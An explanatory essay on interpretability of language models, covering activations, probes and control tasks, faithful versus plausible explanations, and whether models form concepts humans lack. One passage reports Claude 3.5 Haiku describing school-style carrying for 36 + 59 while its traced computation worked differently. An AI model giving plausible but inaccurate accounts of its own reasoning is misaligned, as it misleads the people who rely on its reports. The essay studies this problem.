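# The gap between how people think about language and what language models encode

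## Embeddings, activations and explanations of them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "The cat sat on the", it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes by picking one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the program until its predictions fit a very large body of text, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The finished program consists mostly of these numbers, with no names or comments to explain them. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside such programs.

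Analysts use human words to describe what they find in a language model, reporting, for example, that some part of it responds to French, the past tense or sarcasm. People have these words because they grew up speaking a language and, in many cases, studied its grammar. A model develops its internal representations by learning to predict text, so they may not match human categories. Descriptions in human words may miss distinctions that the model makes or include distinctions that it does not make.

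### From text to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words take several. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, matched brain recordings to the words a person was reading, and represented those words with numbers from Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. Llama cuts "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew". No reader would name "orks" as a part of that word, so the model's units differ from human ones before any computation starts.

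Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called its embedding, which the model looks up. Solar Open 2, a large model from 2026, has 196,608 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Google's Gemma 4 31B has 262,144 tokens and 5,376 numbers per token, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. One can treat each list as the coordinates of a point, like a point on a map but with thousands of dimensions instead of two. This is why analysts describe embeddings as near or far from each other. "Embedding" can also mean a single list that represents a whole sentence or document, and many search systems rank texts by how close these lists are.

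The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in Solar Open 2 and 60 in Gemma 4 31B. Each layer updates the list at every position in the text, in two steps:

- after attention = old list + what attention brings in from other positions
- new list = after attention + what a small network computes from that sum

Attention moves information between positions, and the small network works on each position separately. Both steps add to the existing list of numbers, so the list at layer 20 is the original embedding plus what twenty layers have added. The list for one position at one layer is called an activation. "Representation" is the general word for embeddings and activations, and for the way information is arranged in them. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

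Attention makes an activation depend on context, whereas a token's embedding from the vocabulary is fixed. For example, "bear" has the same embedding in "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear", but its activations differ once attention brings in information from "grizzly" in one case and "couldn't" in the other. Marquardt and colleagues represent a whole word by its last token, so before the first layer "corkscrew" has exactly the same numbers as any other word that ends in the token "crew". At layer 20, the numbers at that position depend on all the preceding text.

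Older systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, which all its senses had to share. To measure how much this loses, Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied three early models that do take context into account. He collected each word's representations from many sentences and calculated how much of their variation a single fixed list could explain. On average, it was under 5 percent in every layer of all three models.

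In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured how context affects words with two meanings, such as "bear", in three models of very different sizes. They used the cosine distance between activations, which for two lists of numbers a and b is 1 − (a·b)/(|a||b|). It is 0 when the lists point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the typical distance between two uses of an ambiguous word was 0.55. For a word that only changed position, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", it was 0.22. The difference may not be due entirely to meaning. One of the sample sentences begins "The bank of the river", and these models compute the activation at "bank" without using any later text, so "river" cannot have affected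 it. Some of the distance must come from different wording before the word.

### Four number words

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that four number words came out with these invented values:

| Number word in context | Activation | Part of speech | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at a rate of 9.6" | (6, 2) | number | percentage |
| "at a rate of 2.4" | (5, 2) | number | percentage |
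| "a fine of $9.6" | (6, −2) | number | sum of money |
| "a fine of $2.4" | (5, −2) | number | sum of money |

Suppose also that the verb "rose" sits at (−5, 0), with other verbs close by.

An analyst who thinks in parts of speech will ask whether the model separates numbers from verbs. The rule "the first coordinate is above zero" sorts every point correctly, so the analyst can truthfully report that the model represents numbers as a class. But this report omits that the second coordinate splits the four number points into percentages and sums of money. Two percentages lie 1 unit apart, a percentage and a sum of money with the same digits lie 4 units apart, and all four number points are more than 10 units from "rose". Clustering the points into two groups therefore gives numbers and verbs, and clustering them into three splits the numbers into percentages and sums of money.

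Both descriptions fit, and so does a third, since the first coordinate is 6 for every 9.6 and 5 for every 2.4. The part-of-speech test gave a perfect score, and repeating it on a thousand more numbers would give another perfect score without revealing the second split. The example is a simplified version of groups that *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) describes in BERT, an early language model from Google.

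### Present, used, described

Finding the split between percentages and money shows that the information is present, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activations. It doesn't show whether the model uses the information or whether a human description captures it.

Whether a distinction appears to be present in a model's activations also depends on the procedure used to look for it. Scott and colleagues found that the distance between two uses of an ambiguous word rises and then partly falls across a model's layers. In their largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, it went from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. Across the same layers, the next-token predictions for the two contexts kept moving further apart. When the researchers replaced the late-layer activation from one context with the one from the other, about 95 percent of the ten most likely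 next tokens matched the context that the inserted activation came from. Some of this match is expected, since the model computes its prediction from the last activation. But the result does show that the late activations still carried the distinction, even though a similarity score makes the two uses look more alike in those layers.

To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. In the toy example, an analyst could change the second coordinate of the activation for "at a rate of 9.6" from 2 to −2 and check whether the most likely next word changes from "percent" to "billion". If it does not, the information is there but this prediction does not depend on it.

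Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a case of this kind. They trained very small two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where every closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. The depth, meaning the number of brackets open at a given point, could matter for this task, and the researchers could read it from the activations. But removing the directions that carried depth did not lower accuracy at all on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a randomly chosen link. In a further experiment, the directions for depth and distance seemed to play some part in steering that attention. The unchanged accuracy therefore does not show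 that the models never use depth, and models this small may not be typical.

A language model can also encode the right answer and give a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at errors on a task in which several candidate values compete. When the model output a wrong value, a simple classifier recovered the correct one from the last layer 74 percent of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, classifiers recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations flips the model's answer.

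The description may also be wrong. In the toy example, "sums of money" fits both of the lower points, but both also follow a dollar sign. The second coordinate may track the sign rather than money. In that case, "a fine of 2.4 million euros" would land among the percentages, and a label that looked right on four examples would fail on the fifth. There may also be no short label that fits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and explicitly does not require that people have a natural way to describe it. A human concept is a distinction that people draw, and a machine concept is one that a model draws and uses. The two may coincide, overlap or differ.

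### Mental models and convincing explanations

The description an analyst tries first depends on what they already believe about language. Psychologists call such a set of beliefs a mental model. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady borrow a definition of mental models as "personal, internal representations of external reality" that people use to deal with the world. A car mechanic and a passenger have different mental models of the same car. Everyone who speaks a language has a mental model of language, and people also form mental models of language models.

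People's training shapes how they think about language. Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest that people with computational and theoretical backgrounds may disagree about how much words like "the" and "of" matter in analysing a text. Many text-processing programs begin by deleting these words. But Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" were among the words whose representations varied most with context. Someone used to deleting them would be unlikely to look for that variation.

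Readers easily accept an explanation that agrees with their mental model, whether or not it is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

A language model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be plausible without being accurate. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a different computation. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn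 the adding itself without such help. The tracing method recovers only a fraction of the model's computation, so the addition may have involved more than these two paths. The written answer would have given a reader no reason for suspicion, since the sum was right and the school method works.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least have made the judge suspicious. They also do not accept human ratings as evidence of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

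Explanations can help people do better work without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

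They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. "These are numbers" explains well how the toy model tells numbers from verbs, but explains poorly why it predicts "percent" after one 9.6 and "billion" after another.

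Analysts use several tools to describe activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property chosen in advance, such as part of speech, from activations. Grouping collects words whose activations lie close together, and analysts name each group afterwards. A feature label is a short description of one direction or unit inside a model that analysts treat as having a single meaning. A written explanation is a prose description of what an activation contains, usually written by another language model. A two-dimensional map plots each activation as a dot. This reduces thousands of coordinates to two, so dots that touch on the map may represent activations that are far apart in the model.

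## Arguments that models draw distinctions people do not expect

### What training rewards

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Each time a cue in the earlier text raises the right token's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, the loss on that token falls from 1.61 to 1.39 nats. The reduction is the same whether the cue is the subject of the sentence or the number of words since the last comma, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever noticed the pattern.

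Many such cues are weak or rare. A cue that lowers the loss by 0.22 nats on one token in every thousand reduces the average loss by only 0.00022 nats. Models have limited capacity, so they will not learn all of these cues. But a model trained on a trillion tokens would have a billion chances to learn this one.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) points out that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a sentence, whereas a predictor needs a probability for every plausible one. A model therefore has to use capacity on features that have no bearing on whether a text sounds right. To compare people with models at prediction, the researchers had 60 people guess each next token in passages from the web, showing them the right answer after each guess. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3,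 the largest model in the comparison, scored 56 percent, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice helped little. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

In a second game, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and estimated the probability that the first was the real one, choosing from eleven options. They again did worse than small models. This result is weaker evidence, because the scoring penalises anyone who is bad at expressing their confidence as a number.

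These models are tiny by current standards, so the experiment is mostly of historical interest. It shows that models overtook people at next-token prediction years ago, but not how they did it. Part of their lead came from how text is split into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62 percent of them, the gap narrowed considerably. A player who has never studied a tokenizer is unlikely to guess "orks" as the middle of "corkscrew". *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may store more general knowledge than people do. A model that has stored the frequencies of thousands of surnames will predict surnames well without drawing any distinction that would surprise a reader.

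Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that interpretability researchers should expect a model to encode more about a text than they know themselves. This conclusion seems right but modest. In the toy example, the distinction between percentages and sums of money helps with prediction and is easy to overlook, but anyone can understand it once someone points it out. The prediction argument gives good reason to expect many distinctions of this sort, but no particular reason to expect distinctions that people could not understand.

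### How readers fill the gaps

Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that people overlook distinctions they could easily understand because of the way they read. Fluent readers take in what a sentence means and rarely notice its structure or the function of each word, so language seems more transparent to them than it is. When an explanation of a language model leaves something out, readers fill the gap from their own understanding of language and mistake the result for knowledge of the model. Sevastjanova and El-Assady call this rationalization.

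They set out the possible outcomes as a decision tree that branches on whether the explanation is faithful, whether it is complete, and what the reader does with it.

| Explanation | Reader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and complete, fits the reader's mental model | keeps the mental model | true understanding |
| Faithful and complete, conflicts with the mental model | changes the mental model | true understanding |
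| Faithful and complete, conflicts with the mental model | refuses to change it | rationalization |
| Unfaithful | believes it and changes the mental model | rationalization |
| Unfaithful | doubts it and changes nothing | no understanding, no direct harm |
| Incomplete, or of unknown faithfulness | may do any of these | uncertain |

The analyst in the toy example, who thinks in parts of speech, might use a tool that correctly reports everything the model does with numbers, including the split between percentages and sums of money. If the analyst already expected the split, the report confirms a correct belief. If not, the analyst may learn from the report that a model can sort numbers by their use. But the analyst may instead decide that the second coordinate is noise or that the tool is unreliable, and keep the false belief that the model treats all numbers alike, even though the explanation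 was correct.

If the tool wrongly reports that the model sorts numbers by size, an analyst who believes the report will misunderstand the model. Sevastjanova and El-Assady consider this the dangerous outcome, and they cite experiments by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which even random highlighting increased people's trust in a program's predictions. A sceptical analyst avoids the error but learns nothing about the model, and may be slower to trust a correct explanation later.

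The explanation "These are numbers" belongs in the last row of the table because it is true but incomplete. Some readers will learn a little from it, some will wrongly conclude that the model makes no further division, and others will learn nothing. This row probably covers most real cases. Sevastjanova and El-Assady concede that complete explanations are difficult and sometimes impossible to produce, so the first three rows describe an ideal.

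The tree has no separate branch for an unfaithful explanation that matches what the reader already believes, such as Claude's claim that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Such an explanation gives the reader no reason to change their mental model, but still leaves them with a false belief about the language model. Sevastjanova and El-Assady present the tree as a thought experiment and do not measure how often readers take each path. Their advice to designers, such as checking from time to time what users have understood, follows from this thought experiment.

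They also start from the stronger claim that language models learn the form of language but not its meaning. They take it from a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that text alone contains no signal from which a system could learn meaning. People, by contrast, learn language from the world around them and from each other. The claim concerns systems that learn only from text, and many later systems also process images.

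The argument about rationalization does not depend on this premise. It requires only that a model's distinctions sometimes differ from those a reader expects, and that explanations leave gaps. A reader can miss a distinction based on meaning, such as the one between percentages and sums of money, as easily as one based on commas. The premise can even cause the error it is supposed to explain, because someone convinced that models handle only form will reject a faithful report that a model groups words by meaning, which is the case in the third row of the table.

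### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a bolder claim than Sevastjanova and El-Assady, that people have no words for some of the distinctions a model makes. They describe human and machine concepts as two sets that overlap, each containing concepts the other lacks. They suggest that a concept only machines have lay behind a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised expert players, and it went on to win. Even where the two sets seem to overlap, Hewitt and colleagues expect a careful comparison to turn up differences, for instance between a model's notion of good code and a programmer's. They assume that human and machine concepts differ and do not try to prove it.

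Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words largely because of confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one hopes to find. Researchers like to discover human concepts inside models. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. The name may lead people to assume that the unit matches human judgements of sentiment even in cases that nobody has checked. Hewitt and colleagues would instead write "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine concept only partly overlaps with the human one.

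A new name also carries a risk. Hewitt and colleagues say it encourages people to treat what it names as different and unknown by default. If the unit turned out to follow human judgements closely, the name would hide that. Only further tests can settle how close the match is, whichever name researchers choose. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

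Hewitt and colleagues also think that ordinary vocabulary shows how detailed an explanation should be. Nobody has a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one particular table, because it would almost never be useful, and a word that applied to everything would convey nothing. Words that stay in use, such as "doomscroll" or the vaguer "vibe", fall between these extremes. People can also combine words to make new ones. Without the word "house", they would have to describe one every time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". As a trial, Hewitt and colleagues taught a model a few new words by training only their embeddings.

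Hewitt and colleagues answer four objections. One is that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since models have already gone from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code. They reply that one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, for reasons people cannot follow, and that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap. Both points are about behaviour, however, and superhuman performance doesn't require unfamiliar concepts. For example, a searchable telephone directory retrieves numbers better than any person can. The reply shows that convergence between M and H is uncertain, but not that it is unlikely.

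Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe new things by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, and say only that it could be long and cumbersome. If so, the missing vocabulary is only a practical obstacle, though a serious one, and the "can't" in their title is too strong.

The other two objections come from researchers who want exact mechanisms. Some hope for a complete map of a model's features and circuits, meaning the groups of parts that work together. Others say that the best explanation of a model is one with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply to the first group that such maps do not scale well to large models, and that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of how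 the animal works. They reply to the second group that nobody can say which level of detail is right, since below the circuits there are single units, then code, silicon and finally atoms. These replies are more convincing, because researchers can already read every number in a model they have on disk and still need help understanding it.

### Counting what words can describe

People can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, where English has only "blue", but English speakers can see the difference and quickly learn the two words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) uses this example to separate having a word from having a representation. It then discusses distinctions inside a model for which people have no adequate concept at all, which it calls xeno-representations, from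 the Greek word for "foreign".

Part of the case that models draw distinctions people do not expect is a counting argument. If some part of a model can be in any of 20 states, and a property is defined as any set of these states, then each state either has a given property or lacks it. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 properties. The 26-letter alphabet gives only 18,278 strings of three letters or fewer (26 of one letter, 676 of two and 17,576 of three). Even if every string named a different property, more than 98 percent of the properties would have no name that short.

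Longer names solve the problem in this small case, because there are more than twelve million strings of up to five letters, enough for every property. But the length needed grows very quickly. The activations in Solar Open 2 have 4,096 numbers each. If each number takes 16 bits, an activation takes 65,536 bits and can be in 2^65,536 states. To give every set of those states its own name, nearly all the names would need to be about 2^65,536 bits long, far more than anyone could write down.

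If the number of states is infinite, as it is when mathematicians treat activations as exact real numbers, some properties have no finite description. The proof goes back to Georg Cantor. One can list all finite descriptions, sorted by length and then alphabetically, and pair each with a different state. One can then define a property that each paired state has exactly when its description does not apply to it. This property differs from the tenth description on the tenth state, and from every other description on the state paired with it, so no description on the list fits it.

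The mathematics is sound, but very little about language models follows from it. A lift in a building with 20 floors also has 20 states, and therefore 1,048,576 properties, one for each set of floors. One of them is "at floor 2, 3, 7, 11 or 16". Nobody has a word for that, and the lift doesn't use it for anything. Nearly all the properties counted are arbitrary sets like this one, in a model as in a lift. Pierucci and colleagues agree, and say that whether trained models use properties beyond human concepts is an empirical question.

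The count also cannot settle the question because Pierucci and colleagues accept computer code as a description. A digital model is a finite program that computes any property it uses, so the relevant part of the program describes that property. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 trillion bits, a tiny fraction of 2^65,536. So no such model could be using a property that has no feasible description. The descriptions that do exist may still be millions of lines of arithmetic that nobody understands, which is the problem interpretability researchers face.

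Much of the paper's value lies in two distinctions that do not depend on the counting. Pierucci and colleagues use "representation" only for an internal structure that reliably tracks some regularity across contexts and takes part in the model's computation. An arbitrary set of states does not meet this definition. Bracket depth might not meet it either in the models Sharma and colleagues studied, because they could read it from the models but remove it without loss of accuracy.

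They also distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations, record which texts activate it, remove it and measure what changes, without being able to say what it stands for. Similarly, biologists have described the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of sperm whale calls, but much of what the calls are for remains unknown. A candidate xeno-representation would be a structure that researchers can find repeatedly, that has specific effects when they change it, and for which every label they try is poor or unstable.

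Pierucci and colleagues do not report finding a xeno-representation, and their examples are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes what a program returns. "An expectation that turns out wrong" loosely covers all of these, but the model might be tracking something more exact. They attribute the lack of real cases to how researchers search. Most methods start from a human category and look for it in the model, and even methods that start without categories usually count a result as a success if people can name it. This is a fair warning about the existing evidence, but it only explains why xeno-representations might have gone unnoticed and gives no reason to think they exist.

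The test would also be hard to pass convincingly. People may later find an ordinary name for a direction that no current label fits. Labels can also be unstable because a direction mixes several familiar things, in which case researchers should separate them rather than look for an alien concept. The notation also varies. Pierucci and colleagues use H for the part of a model's representations that people can interpret, so their H lies entirely inside M. For Hewitt and colleagues, H also includes human concepts that the model lacks.

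### Alien concepts

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes machine concepts that people do not yet understand from "alien concepts", which people could never understand. People may come to understand some unfamiliar concepts through effort, a good explanation or a translation. Four chess grandmasters, for example, learned concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to the behaviour of AI systems built on neural networks.

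They call a general version of this Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important about how such an intelligence behaves, while the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The strong form allows people as much time as they need, along with notes, memory aids and other tools, so nobody has to hold the whole explanation in their head.

The conjecture is inspired by computer science, where any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above a certain threshold can likewise follow any explanation that another such mind uses. Nobody has shown this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no arguments for it. They also leave its central terms for later work, including how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. They do argue that interpretability depends on at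 least the weak form of the conjecture, because better tools would not help if the concepts that matter most in a model were beyond human understanding.

The conjecture is hard to confirm or refute. Every machine concept that people learn counts in its favour, but this evidence leaves out any concepts that people can't learn. Failing to explain a concept doesn't refute the conjecture, because someone might still explain it later, even after ten years of failed attempts. In practice, analysts can't tell a concept that people are unable to understand from one that nobody has explained well yet, and both require the same work.

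### Do models converge, and on what?

One serious argument that these worries are exaggerated is that models may all be learning the structure of the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Text and images would be two kinds of shadow, and a capable enough model could infer the underlying reality from either. If people's concepts also reflect the structure of the world, one might hope that models will end up with similar ones.

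One reason to expect models to converge is that each task rules out some ways of representing the data, so a model that handles more tasks has fewer options left. Larger models are also more likely to be capable of the best solution, and so to arrive at the same one.

To test the idea, Huh and colleagues measured whether a language model and an image model represent the same things as similar. They used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model and the ten pictures closest to it in the image model. The score was the fraction of those ten captions whose pictures were also among the ten closest pictures. Language models that were better at prediction tended to match image models more closely, even though they had learned only from text. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more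 similar to each other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size alone can inflate some of the scores behind such claims, for two reasons. First, when activations contain many numbers and the test includes few items, some measures indicate similarity between unrelated representations. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

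Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, and then run the whole comparison again, including the search for the best pair of layers. Any similarity that remains is chance. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold

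With an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, for example, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or 0.14.

On a common global measure, which compares the similarities among all the items at once, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. On local measures like the one Huh and colleagues used, which check only which items are each other's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the original idea.

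Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that the original test used only 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so two models can match because there are no alternatives. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle for an image model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. For one pair of models, they measured an overlap of 0.135 on the original collection, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When they searched 15 million items instead, the overlap fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance but amounts to fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. The overlap held steady only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.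 Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the detail within them differently.

The debate over global convergence is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the disputed studies partly measure different things. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the drop that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to a change of scale. Shi and colleagues also attribute the loss of the global trend to correcting the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, this correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the trend with model size kept its direction.

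Even complete convergence between models, though, would tell us little about whether people can understand them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone does not determine what a representation is about, and that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. Pierucci and colleagues add that two models could converge on a distinction that has no adequate description in human terms. The pressure toward convergence is the same one the prediction argument describes. Models learn whatever structure in the data helps with the task, and that structure may include patterns that people ignore.

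Some evidence links models to people directly. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which neural networks resemble activity in the brain, and others in which models and people judge similar images alike. Much of this work concerns vision, and models and people can be similar on average yet differ in many details. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses may capture different information. Touch, for example, conveys the shape of an object but not its colour. For language, the best reason to expect overlap may be that people wrote most of the training text, so the categories they use are among its strongest regularities, as Pierucci and colleagues accept.

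The toy example shows how much the two kinds of agreement can differ. Suppose a second model places the same four number words twice as far apart. In both models, the two percentages are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two sums of money, so the models agree on every item and score 1. A reader who sorts numbers by their digits would instead pair the percentage 9.6 with $9.6 and the percentage 2.4 with $2.4, and would score 0 with either model.

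## Tests that look for human categories: probes and text recovery

The usual way to look for a human concept in a model is to train a probe. To test for parts of speech, an analyst runs sentences through the model, saves the activation for each word, and trains the probe to predict the word's part of speech from that activation alone, without changing the model. The analyst then scores the probe on sentences it has not seen. Between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes to build a rich catalogue of the information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

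A probe's score can be misleading. It may be high because the probe learned the task by itself, or low because the analyst chose the wrong category.

### How a probe works

The simplest kind is a linear probe:

probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the activation, A holds a row of weights for each category, and b holds one extra number for each category. To score a category, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in that category's row, then adds up the products and the category's extra number. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Training adjusts A and b until the correct category usually gets the highest probability.

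In the toy example, a probe for numbers and verbs could use the weights (1, 0) for "number" and (−1, 0) for "verb", with b at zero. The activation (6, 2) for "at a rate of 9.6" then scores 6 and −6, which gives "number" a probability above 0.9999. Both weights on the second coordinate are zero, so the part-of-speech test did not detect the split between percentages and sums of money. A second probe could detect it with the weights (0, 1) for "percentage" and (0, −1) for "sum of money", but only if the analyst thought to train one. It would score the same activation 2 and −2 and give "percentage" a probability of 0.98.

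A linear probe can only add up weighted coordinates of the activation h. A larger probe has an intermediate layer, as in softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and g replaces negative numbers with zero. This layer lets the probe combine coordinates in ways that addition cannot, so it detects more. But it also makes it harder to tell how much of what the probe detects was already explicit in the activation.

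### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy. The model may arrange words by part of speech, or its activations may only identify each word. In the second case, the grammatical information comes from the probe, which has memorised that "the" is a determiner and "cat" is a noun.

To tell how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training it a second time on random labels. Each distinct word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it everywhere. If "cat" draws "adverb", every "cat" in the training and test sentences counts as an adverb. A language model has no way of learning these labels from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

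selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, using about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Intermediate layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Intermediate layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

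The large probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real parts of speech, but by more than 21 points on random labels. Even the linear probe learned 71 percent of the random labels. The large probe's near-perfect score on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have reached a similar score by memorising words. Cutting its intermediate layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made memorising harder. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe scored slightly higher with random answers (93.0 percent) than with real ones (92.3 percent).

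A large probe may also create a distinction that the model does not encode. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the corpus tags "Systems" as a singular proper noun, but the large probe often labeled it plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate signs of plurals and proper nouns in the activation. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on an untrained network that mixed ELMo's word embeddings at random. The probe was barely more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained network, but selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify from the second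 layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the layer encodes about grammar.

Other researchers agree that probe results need a comparison but dispute the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets the labels by prompting the model. The method reached 74 percent on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that all success on random labels comes from the probe.

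*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short a message could convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message can be short if a simple rule links activations to labels, whereas arbitrary labels need a long one. Its length therefore reflects how hard the labels are to extract as well as whether a probe gets them right. The paper reports that the result does not depend on careful tuning of the probe.

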